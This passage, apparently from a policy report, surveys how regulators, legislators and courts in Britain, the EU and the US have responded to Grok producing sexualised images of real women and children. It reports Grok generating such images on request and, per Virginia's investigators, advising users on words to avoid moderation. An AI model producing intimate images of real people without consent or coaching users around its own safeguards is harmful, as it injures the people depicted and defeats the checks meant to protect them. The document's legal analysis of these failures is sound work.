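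Ofcom was still gathering evidence in the X case in October, according to its own page, and had not issued a provisional notice, which must come before any final decision and which X may contest. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) went further, reporting that the case had entered a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test in which reporters found that Grok made sexualised images of people when told that they did not consent. Some coverage left the impression that this was Ofcom's finding.

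The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) records that on 20 October members of Parliament asked Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, about the regulator's pace. He acknowledged a perception that Ofcom was slow and legalistic, but said it had needed to write codes of practice before it could enforce them, and that two of its people were in court that week against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. He also said Ofcom hadn't known what Grok had done until it investigated. His defence has considerable merit, since a hasty decision that X overturned on appeal would help nobody. But Parliament gave Ofcom powers to demand records, and 11 months is a long time to establish how a feature worked when most of its output was public.

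The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, may be able to go further. It is investigating whether X and xAI handled personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards, in both the development and the use of Grok. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data whether or not the edited version is sexual, so data protection law might cover an edit that puts someone in a bikini or removes a Muslim woman's hijab, regardless of whether the result counts as intimate.

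Enforcement powers vary a lot between countries. Canada's privacy commissioner can recommend changes and go to the Federal Court if a company refuses, but can't fine it. India's government sent X a formal notice demanding action, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. French prosecutors have the strongest powers because their investigation is criminal. They searched X's Paris offices in February, and in March Le Monde reported that they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That suspicion is unproven, although X's head of product did boast of record engagement during the flood.

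### The app that Ofcom can't reach

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok app created illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't make pornography. Chatbots that can make pornography must have age checks under the Act.

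The same request to Grok could therefore fall under the main duties on illegal content if a man made it in a public thread on X, but outside them if he made it in the app. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. Enforcing those rules might stop a 15-year-old from seeing the picture, but it would not help the woman in it. By January 2026, Ofcom had already fined one nudification site for lacking robust age checks.

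British criminal law covers people who use AI to make intimate images of others without their consent. Sharing such images was already illegal, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create or request them. A man who uses the Grok app to make an intimate image of a colleague without consent may therefore be committing a crime, but Ofcom has no power to ask xAI why the app produced the image.

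### Europe's duty to look for risks

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, such a platform must check at least once a year for "systemic risks" that come from its design or use. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The platform must also assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

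This is quite close to a safety framework in method, since the company studies its own product and writes up the result. But the legislature chose the list of risks, which clearly covers sexual images of women and children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the case will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special report on Grok's functions before introducing them.

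X's annual reports don't suggest that it took the subject seriously. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal researcher Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. One called child sexual abuse material (CSAM) a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". The reports also treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages, although a child whose photograph a stranger alters may not have an account.

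X could reply that it didn't have to assess Grok because Grok was xAI's product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a system related to it, so it belonged in the reports either way. The latest report is much harder for X to defend than the earlier ones, which came before users could summon Grok in public threads.

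Two recent cases suggest that the Commission would treat this omission as a breach. In November it reached the preliminary view that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how its feed can draw people into harmful sequences of videos (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On 3 December it reached a similar view about Meta's assessment of scam advertisements, a risk that had stayed largely unchanged through the first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. If an inadequate assessment can break the law, a missing one should too, provided the Commission agrees that X was responsible for assessing Grok.

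The same cases show how slow the process is. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Meta case opened in April 2024, about 31 months before these findings. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive around August 2028. Meta can now read the file and respond, after which the Commission can issue a decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Grok case may well go faster, because the facts are simpler and the images caused an outcry, but the Commission is not obliged to hurry.

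Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules when it hasn't enforced its existing ones. Her point is strong in the case of X, but the duty on systemic risk applies only to very large platforms, and most nudification sites are far too small to be covered.

### What changed before any ruling

X changed its product while officials were asking questions. It introduced its first restriction around Ofcom's deadline of 9 January, and announced its measures against undressing real people two days after Ofcom opened its case. Malaysia restored access to Grok later that month and Indonesia did so at the start of February, after X gave assurances. Cheshire told Parliament in October that X was an example of a company that had changed.

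The threat of regulation probably helped to produce the quick restriction, given the timing. But journalists, politicians and victims were also pressing X in the same ten days, and only X knows whose pressure mattered. Reuters' tests showed within days that the fix was partial, and no regulator had yet checked whether it worked.

The Asian blocks were crude because they cut off every user in the country, including people using the product for harmless tasks such as spreadsheets. But unlike the investigations, they immediately lost the company its users there, and it had to offer something to get them back. Ofcom can ask a court for a similar order only in the most serious cases of continuing breach, and says it is unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on free expression.

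### What the new rules require

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, has a criminal part and a part about platforms. The criminal part applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real pictures. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image wasn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act makes exceptions for some people, such as those who pass an image to the police in good faith.

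The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly carry users' content. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, or someone acting for them, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The duty came too late to help the people who reported images to X in January 2026, four months before it began. xAI's own removal process dates from May, probably because of the new duty.

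The Act doesn't ban offering tools that make the images, and it gives victims no new right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares sexual fakes of them, with set damages of $150,000 or more. The bill still needs approval from the House of Representatives.

The EU prohibits selling, putting into service and using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate CSAM, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act that lawmakers adopted on 8 July 2026, and has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's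 intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a general image editor can stay on sale if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. These safeguards are the company's main defence. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from most of its duties, so a user who requests a nudified image will usually be dealt with under national criminal law instead.

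It is not yet clear what "adequate" means. The Commission has published draft guidelines, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that they are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The definition matters a great deal for Grok, because a regulator could take the 3% of successful requests that Fontana and colleagues found after the January block as evidence that the filter mostly works or that it fails every day.

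Minnesota's ban, in force since 1 August 2026, applies to companies whose apps and websites let users create sexualised images of people without their consent. The state can fine these companies up to $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. Unlike the EU's penalty, Minnesota's grows with each violation. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum EU fine of $700 million, and 1,400 violations in Minnesota could cost it as much.

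Britain has supplemented its criminal law with new rules for platforms. On 9 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. In 2025 it had proposed that platforms use hash matching, which compares uploads with known abusive images. This helps stop known images from being reposted, but it doesn't detect new ones. A company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met the duties they cover, but it may use other methods if it can justify them.

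### xAI's case against Minnesota

xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026, shortly before the ban took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution seldom allows, and that it covers far too much. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) gives some of its examples. The law might apply to pictures of shirtless men, harmless pictures of people in swimwear, and satire. xAI supplied an AI-made image of two well-known politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

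It also objected to the size of the penalty. A business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion:

100,000 images × $500,000 = $50 billion

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the company lets 100,000 unlawful images through and gets the highest fine for each one, which a business is unlikely to plan for. Still, a law that could in theory bankrupt a company over its filter's mistakes gives it a strong reason to block anything doubtful, including some lawful pictures.

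Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law at the end of July. On 4 September he also denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law until the case was over. He wrote that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State".

xAI's own position made it hard to show such harm. It told the court that it strictly prohibits users from making nude or sexualised images of people without consent. If its safeguards enforce that rule, a ban on the same images should cost it little. xAI's reply has to be that the law reaches well beyond its own rule, which is why it relied so heavily on sumo wrestlers and swimwear.

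The company also told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts for creating child-exploitation images and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These are serious efforts, but the figures don't cover images of adults or show how many requests the safeguards missed.

The September ruling was based on harm, and the court still has to decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, so xAI may yet win. A judge might also uphold the ban for realistic nudes and narrow it for everything else, which would bring Minnesota's law closer to the European version.

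### One photograph under each rule

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a general chatbot and asks for a realistic nude. The chatbot makes it, and he posts it on a large social network. The table shows what each set of rules would do at each stage, if all of them applied where he lives.

| Rules | Before the image exists | Once it is online | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | No duty on the chatbot's maker | The network must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Prison for the man; penalties for a network that ignores requests |
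| EU ban on nudification tools | The maker must have adequate safeguards | No removal duty | Fine for the maker |
| Minnesota | The maker must not let users do this | No removal duty | Fine for each image |
| UK rules | A crime to ask for it, but no duty on the maker of a purely private chatbot | The network must take it down swiftly and limit its spread | Prosecution of the man; fine for the network |
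| Digital Services Act | A very large network must assess its own risky features before launch | The network must deal with reports of illegal content | Fine for the network |

Only the European and Minnesotan bans give the chatbot's maker a duty that would prevent the image from being made. If the chatbot belongs to the social network, as Grok does, British and EU law also require an assessment before launch, and already did in December 2025. A serious assessment of the edit button would almost certainly have found the problem. If a regulator fines X in 2028 for not carrying one out, it will be enforcing a rule that could have prevented the harm, but the fine will come too late to do more than punish X for what happened to these victims.

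The removal rules depend on the victim to find the picture and ask for its removal. In the two days allowed for removing it, many people can save it. If someone sends it to friends in a private chat, she may never learn that it exists.

The bans apply less clearly when a user asks for a picture of someone in a bikini instead of a nude. The Take It Down Act covers exposed genitals, pubic areas, anuses and women's nipples, along with sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. The EU ban covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. An ordinary bikini picture seems to fall outside both, though one showing a transparent bikini might not. British law is somewhat broader because it treats a person covered only by underwear as being in an intimate state, but it is open to argument whether that includes swimwear.

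This gap is serious because about half of the images in Bouchaud's count showed people in minimal attire, and much of the public anger was about these pictures. Many of them might be lawful under the bans passed in response, though separate CSAM laws cover more of the pictures of children. To cover these pictures of adults, legislators would have to define the abuse by what the user did to the photograph, such as removing a real person's clothes in a sexualised way, rather than by which parts of the body are visible. That definition would cover more of the harm, but it would also strengthen xAI's argument about harmless swimwear.

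### Speech, mistakes and companies abroad

The free-speech objection is most convincing where rules require platforms to remove published pictures. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the Take It Down Act would encourage platforms to delete pictures before checking whether they are unlawful. A platform has 48 hours to act on a removal request, and it risks penalties if it keeps an unlawful picture but almost nothing if it deletes a lawful one. The Act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal to the person who posted the picture. Somebody could use a false request to get a news photograph or an embarrassing but legitimate image removed.

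Supporters can answer that few news photographs meet the narrow definition of an intimate image. They also have good reason to want a short deadline, because an image spreads fastest in its first hours. Congress could keep the deadline but add an appeal process and a penalty for knowingly false requests. Those changes would resolve much of the objection without greatly harming genuine victims.

The image tool itself can also block too much. A cautious filter might refuse a breast-cancer leaflet, a life drawing, or a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch asked legislators not to endanger open-source development through overregulation. It still called for reasonable safeguards with continuous monitoring, and for the tool to ask for consent whenever someone depicts a real person. A user can lie about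 consent, so the question alone won't stop a determined abuser, but it would make it harder for him to claim a misunderstanding.

Wrongly refusing an edit usually does less harm than wrongly removing something already published. The user can try another picture or program, and no published work is lost. If the tool wrongly allows an edit, a third person is harmed. That is a good reason to set stricter rules for generation than for publication, at least for altered photographs of real people.

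The digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepted that the EU ban claimed to address real harms but objected that lawmakers had rushed it through in a package meant to simplify the AI Act, although the Act already had a procedure for revising its list of banned practices. EDRi also pointed out that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU, so a European firm could continue to sell a nudification tool abroad.

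Enforcement against companies based elsewhere is harder still. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that in September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine. The European Commission had imposed the fine in late 2025 after a two-year investigation, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users. The fine did not concern Grok's images, but the US could also oppose one that did. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. Ofcom takes a similar view, and adds that British law doesn't require X to hide anything from people in other countries.

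Unlike X, many nudification sites have no publicly visible owner, staff or revenue in Europe. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, although their owners had known the date since July. It would be unfair to judge the ban by its first day alone.

Regulators can still act against the businesses these sites depend on. In Britain a court can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block a site. Ofcom says some high-risk sites are no longer available from British internet addresses. The European Commission has demanded information about nudification apps from Apple, Google and Meta, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Those companies can't easily disappear, and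 many customers find such apps through the app stores they run and the advertising they sell.

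## Can companies be sued over their safety promises and their products?

Regulators decide which cases to open and how long to spend on them, but anyone with a legal claim can sue a company without waiting for a regulator. SpaceX, which owns both xAI and X, faces more than a dozen suits from people who say Grok made sexual images of them, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story. Two states and the city of Baltimore have also sued. The rulings reported so far concern where and how these cases will proceed, not whether the company is liable.

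The plaintiffs rely mainly on two kinds of law. Consumer protection law covers what a company told people, so it can make a voluntary promise enforceable. Plaintiffs can use product liability and negligence law even if the company promised nothing, because these cover what it built and released.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

American federal and state laws prohibit deceptive business practices. A state generally has to show that the company made a claim to consumers, or kept quiet about something important, and that this would have misled a reasonable person. The claim must also be of a kind that affects what people do, such as whether they open an account or post a photograph. To get penalties, the state often has to show that the violation was wilful, which in Virginia and Oregon means that the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law.

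The state doesn't have to show that the company was required to say anything. No law required X to announce in January 2026 that it had stopped the @Grok account from undressing real people in images. But a company that chooses to advertise its filters can't lie about them, any more than a carmaker can lie about its brakes.

Much of what companies publish about safety is too vague to sue over. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, covers Bouck v. Meta, in which people who had lost money in an investment scam advertised on Facebook argued that Meta's terms of service amounted to a promise to keep such ads off the site. In March 2026 the judge disagreed, finding that the terms required users not to post scams and described Meta's own efforts against fraud only "in aspirational terms".

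That was a claim for breach of contract, and a court might read the same words differently in a deception case. Still, the ruling suggests that a usage policy forbidding customers to undress people isn't a promise that the model will refuse. "We have implemented measures to prevent this", however, describes the product, and someone can test it. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of statement. xAI's old numerical limits for releasing a model were specific enough that they could turn out to be false, unlike the wording that replaced them.

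### What Virginia and Oregon allege

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, filed separate but coordinated suits against SpaceX in their own state courts. These were the first suits by states over Grok's images. SpaceX had told investors in an October filing that Virginia was considering legal action, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

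Virginia mainly challenges what the companies said in January. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that Jones calls X's statements about preventing edits of real people in revealing clothes "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make such pictures in the standalone app and on Grok's website. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) adds that the state considers the company's assurance of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation to be a lie.

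Both states draw heavily on journalists' investigations, but Jones also has some evidence of his own. His investigators found that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot would advise users to avoid words that triggered moderation. He also cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour. The prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage.

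SpaceX can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that X's January announcement promised a worldwide block only for the @Grok account, so pictures from the standalone app don't strictly contradict it. But a literally true statement can still mislead, and an ordinary user who read that X had stopped Grok from undressing people could easily have concluded that this included the standalone app. Twelve days after the announcement, CBS News also got a forbidden picture from the Grok tool on X itself. The "zero tolerance" claim is harder to judge, because a court might treat it either as a statement of attitude, which companies may exaggerate to some extent, or as a claim about what X removes.

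Oregon's case is more ambitious. Rayfield also alleges that the companies failed to disclose known, significant defects, and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If a court accepts this last claim, the companies could lose even if everything they said in January was true. But the claim may be hard to win, because rules on unconscionable practices usually concern sellers who exploit their customers, and many of the people Grok undressed in images weren't buying anything.

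Virginia's case has a similar difficulty. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, says the suit is for the millions of Virginians with X accounts who were misled about the safety of their data and images. That fits a woman who kept posting photographs because she believed the January announcement, but not a woman who never used X and whose colleague uploaded her picture, because she did not rely on anything X said.

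Outside court, X's safety team posted on the day of the filings that it had acted to block such prompts and worked with law enforcement, and that people had made the material by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". SpaceX is also suing at least two users. Blaming users is a weak defence to the deception claim, because if X told people that a safeguard worked and it didn't, a user's bad intentions don't make the statement true. Users' intentions matter more to Oregon's claim about the tool itself, although during the flood in January users only had to ask for the material.

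### What the penalties could add up to

Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon will specify its penalties at trial, and its law allows up to $25,000. The maximum is easy to calculate once a court has decided what to count:

maximum penalty = cap per violation × number of wilful violations

Neither state has published a number of violations, so the numbers in this table are only examples.

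| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Virginia, at $2,500 | Oregon, at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement by the company | 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| An image of a resident of the state | 10,000 | $25 million | $250 million |
| An account holder whom the company misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

How the court counts violations therefore matters far more than the tenfold difference between the caps. Popular AI reports that Oregon is asking the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. On a narrow reading, that would produce the total in the first row, which is negligible for SpaceX. The state could also argue that each user who read a misrepresentation counts as a separate violation, which would bring the total closer to the last row. A judge can set a penalty far below the cap, and would probably do so rather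 than fine a company $25 billion over a few announcements.

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools avoids most of this argument by setting a maximum fine for each unlawful access or download. But a federal appeals court has put the law on hold at xAI's request, after the trial judge refused to, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

The other remedies may matter more than the penalties. Both states want the companies to give up profits from violations. Virginia argues that limiting image generation to X subscribers in January didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". If the court agrees, the companies might have to give up some of the subscription income earned since then. Both states also want injunctions, court orders to stop the unlawful practices. A vague order against misleading consumers would mostly change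 what X announces, but an order to stop Grok from undressing real people would change the product, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying it.

The people in the pictures would get little money from any of this. Penalties go to the state, and Virginia is seeking restitution for consumers. If that means refunds for people who paid for Grok, some of the money could go to the people who made the images.

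### Other officials who could sue

Baltimore sued eight months before the states did. The city alleges that xAI illegally promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). It is suing under its own consumer protection ordinance and seeks civil penalties and an injunction (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). A city needs no special AI law to bring such a case, so a company that makes a safety claim nationwide may have to defend it in many courts.

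California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January. MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026) quotes him urging xAI to act immediately, but Virginia and Oregon went to court first. Also in January, a group of attorneys general wrote to xAI that the ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". The Washington State Attorney General's Office says the group asked xAI to assure them that its new safeguards were effective, durable and consistently enforced. The letter could help the states prove that later violations were wilful, because it warned the company.

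The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices to investigate AI companies. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might change how it designs its models.

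A subpoena legally requires a company to hand over records, so the FTC can compare them with what the company told the public. Neither the scorecards' publishers nor the embedded evaluators can force a company to do this. The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law, and an investigation of this kind may end without a case.

### When the design is the wrong

In a product liability case, the plaintiff argues that the product was defective when the company released it. If she claims the design was defective, she usually has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. She must also show that the defect caused her injury. She doesn't need a contract with the company, so product liability suits someone who merely appears in a photograph better than consumer protection law does.

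Negligence is similar but focuses on whether the company took reasonable care. The plaintiff must first show that the company owed her a duty of care. This can be difficult because American courts often hold that nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person's crime unless there is a special relationship. In Bouck, the judge decided that the plaintiffs didn't need to show such a relationship, because they alleged that Meta had done more than "sit idle" while others committed fraud. People suing over Grok can make the same argument, since Grok generated the pictures and, on X, published them.

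The evidence on alternative designs is unusually good, because rival chatbots produced none of the pictures that Reuters requested in January. Virginia alleges that most major developers designed their products so that they could not make any sexualised images. xAI can answer that adults may lawfully want such images and that no filter is perfect. This is a fair argument for allowing nudes of invented people, but it doesn't explain why Grok accepted photographs of real people.

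Other parts of the claim are harder to establish. Judges have often treated software as a service or as speech instead of a product. Some courts also limit product liability to physical injury and property damage, but the harm from a fabricated picture is mostly psychological, so plaintiffs tend to add claims for invasion of privacy or emotional distress.

One suit tests whether design liability extends to developers whose models other companies use in their apps. In March 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser filed a proposed class action in California for three people. It alleges that real photographs of them were turned into child sexual abuse material with Grok, including through other companies' apps that had licensed the model. The firm later added Stability AI as a defendant, claiming that the company trained its open-weight models on such material and released them without adequate safeguards,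 so that they became the basis for other companies' nudification apps. If a court accepted that theory, developers of open-weight models would have to consider foreseeable abuse before releasing a model, because they can't recall it afterwards.

### What has happened to the victims' suits

The best-known plaintiff is Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children. She sued xAI in New York in mid-January 2026. According to Newsday, she alleges that users had Grok alter a photograph of her, fully dressed at 14, to show her in a bikini, and had it make sexualised pictures of her as an adult.

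Her case has mostly been about where it should be heard. The judge denied her request for an emergency order within days and asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). After the court ordered the transfer, she asked an appeals court to intervene. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July the judge refused to pause the transfer while the appeals court decided, because she hadn't shown that her petition was likely to succeed. That ruling did not decide whether xAI had wronged her.

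xAI has also sued St. Clair. It argues that she broke its terms of service by going to court in New York, and in August it asked a Texas court to keep that case alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. She called the countersuit "really just ridiculous". Fortune (2026) notes that X's terms send federal lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas, although its headquarters are in the Western District. Ten of the northern district's 11 active judges were appointed by Republican presidents, and a plaintiff's choice of courthouse affects which judge gets a case. X hasn't explained its choice.

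The main proposed class action has gone better for the plaintiffs. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that it seeks an injunction as well as compensatory, statutory and punitive damages for everyone in the class. Four people are now suing under pseudonyms. One, a woman from South Carolina, alleges that she posted a fully clothed photograph on X on 2 January and found Grok's sexualised version of it there the next day. Another, who isn't alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child. She learned in February that he had been arrested.

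In May xAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs use their real names, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026). If someone suing over a fake nude is named, people will know whose picture to look for. Naming plaintiffs can generally be justified because courts are public and a defendant may want witnesses who know the plaintiff to come forward. On 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms and found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

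xAI then asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to send it to Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes the company's argument that three of the plaintiffs had twice clicked "Got it" on notices about X's new terms and then continued to use their accounts. Three other judges in the same district had already enforced the Texas clause. In late September the judge nevertheless refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

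Grok's terms failed a similar test in August, in an unrelated privacy case. PPC Land reports that the user had typed his questions into a black screen, and the judge found that he hadn't had "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause sending disputes to Texas. These rulings differ from the one in St. Clair's case, and the result seems to depend heavily on the court and on how the company displayed its terms.

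In August, someone who describes herself as a survivor of child sexual abuse filed a proposed class action in California. She alleges that xAI trains Grok on the model's own abusive output, causing it to produce more, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she can prove this, xAI would find it much harder to blame individual users. The writer Amani Al-Khatahtbeh filed another suit in November.

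In Britain, the member of Parliament Jess Asato is suing SpaceX over sexualised images of her. According to Claims Journal, the company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach anyone's right to privacy. That defence might protect a cartoon, but if it also covered realistic pictures, a "made with AI" label would be enough to make almost any fake nude acceptable, even though the victim's colleagues would still have seen it.

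### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a social network over what its users post. Under Section 230, a court cannot treat an online service provider as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If someone posts a defamatory message on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who posted it but not Meta.

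The outcome depends on who provided the information. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. On X, Grok made a new picture from a user's photograph and a user's instruction, and Grok's own account posted it.

The argument for protecting xAI is that the user caused all of this. According to GZERO Media, Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the industry group Chamber of Progress, argued generally that a model's output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions" the user enters. Without protection, companies might be sued whenever someone got a model to produce something unlawful, and they could respond by blocking a lot of harmless material.

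But Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it doesn't cover what a chatbot produces, according to Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. An article in the Daily Journal responds to the claim that models only rearrange existing words by pointing out that people do too and can still be sued for defamation. The argument against protection seems to be the better one in the case of altered photographs, because the user supplies a picture of a dressed woman and the company's model adds the nude body, which is what harms her.

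Courts have begun to make the same distinction in cases about text and advertising. In Bouck, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false wording in the scam ads. The judge accepted that the wording wouldn't have existed without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that it was "still the creation of Meta" and that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage. On the same day he dismissed a similar case, Suddeth v. Meta, because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithm had shown the scammers' own ads to more people.

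If other courts follow this reasoning, X would keep its protection when a user uploads a fake nude made elsewhere, but could lose it for a picture that Grok made. X also couldn't easily defend itself by saying that nobody at the company had looked at the picture. When Meta argued that only software had reviewed the ads, the judge called the answer "confounding", since Meta had decided to use the software.

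Bouck is still a modest precedent. It is one trial judge's early ruling about advertisements, and he dismissed the case in June anyway, because a claim that Meta's own false statements had led people to buy shares belonged under federal securities law. Claims over intimate images won't have that problem. The law firm Crowell & Moring's August overview, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), finds that lower courts have reached different conclusions on generative AI. One court protected a platform that used AI to moderate posts, which means a company doesn't lose its protection by filtering. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the dismissal stage.

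None of the reported rulings on Grok decides whether Section 230 covers its images. Rulings on how Section 230 applies to AI output are scarce, partly because companies don't always invoke it. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation law and never raised Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win on other grounds.

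The states have another way around the problem. Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's words, but Virginia is suing over what the companies themselves said. In October 2025, the Richmond court where Jones filed his case held that Section 230 didn't bar a similar suit, Virginia's consumer protection case against TikTok, and let it go ahead on all counts, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office. A Minnesota court reached the same result in March 2026 because the state was objecting to "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026).

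### What the chatbot death cases add

The design argument has gone furthest in cases about suicide. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, not a channel for speech.

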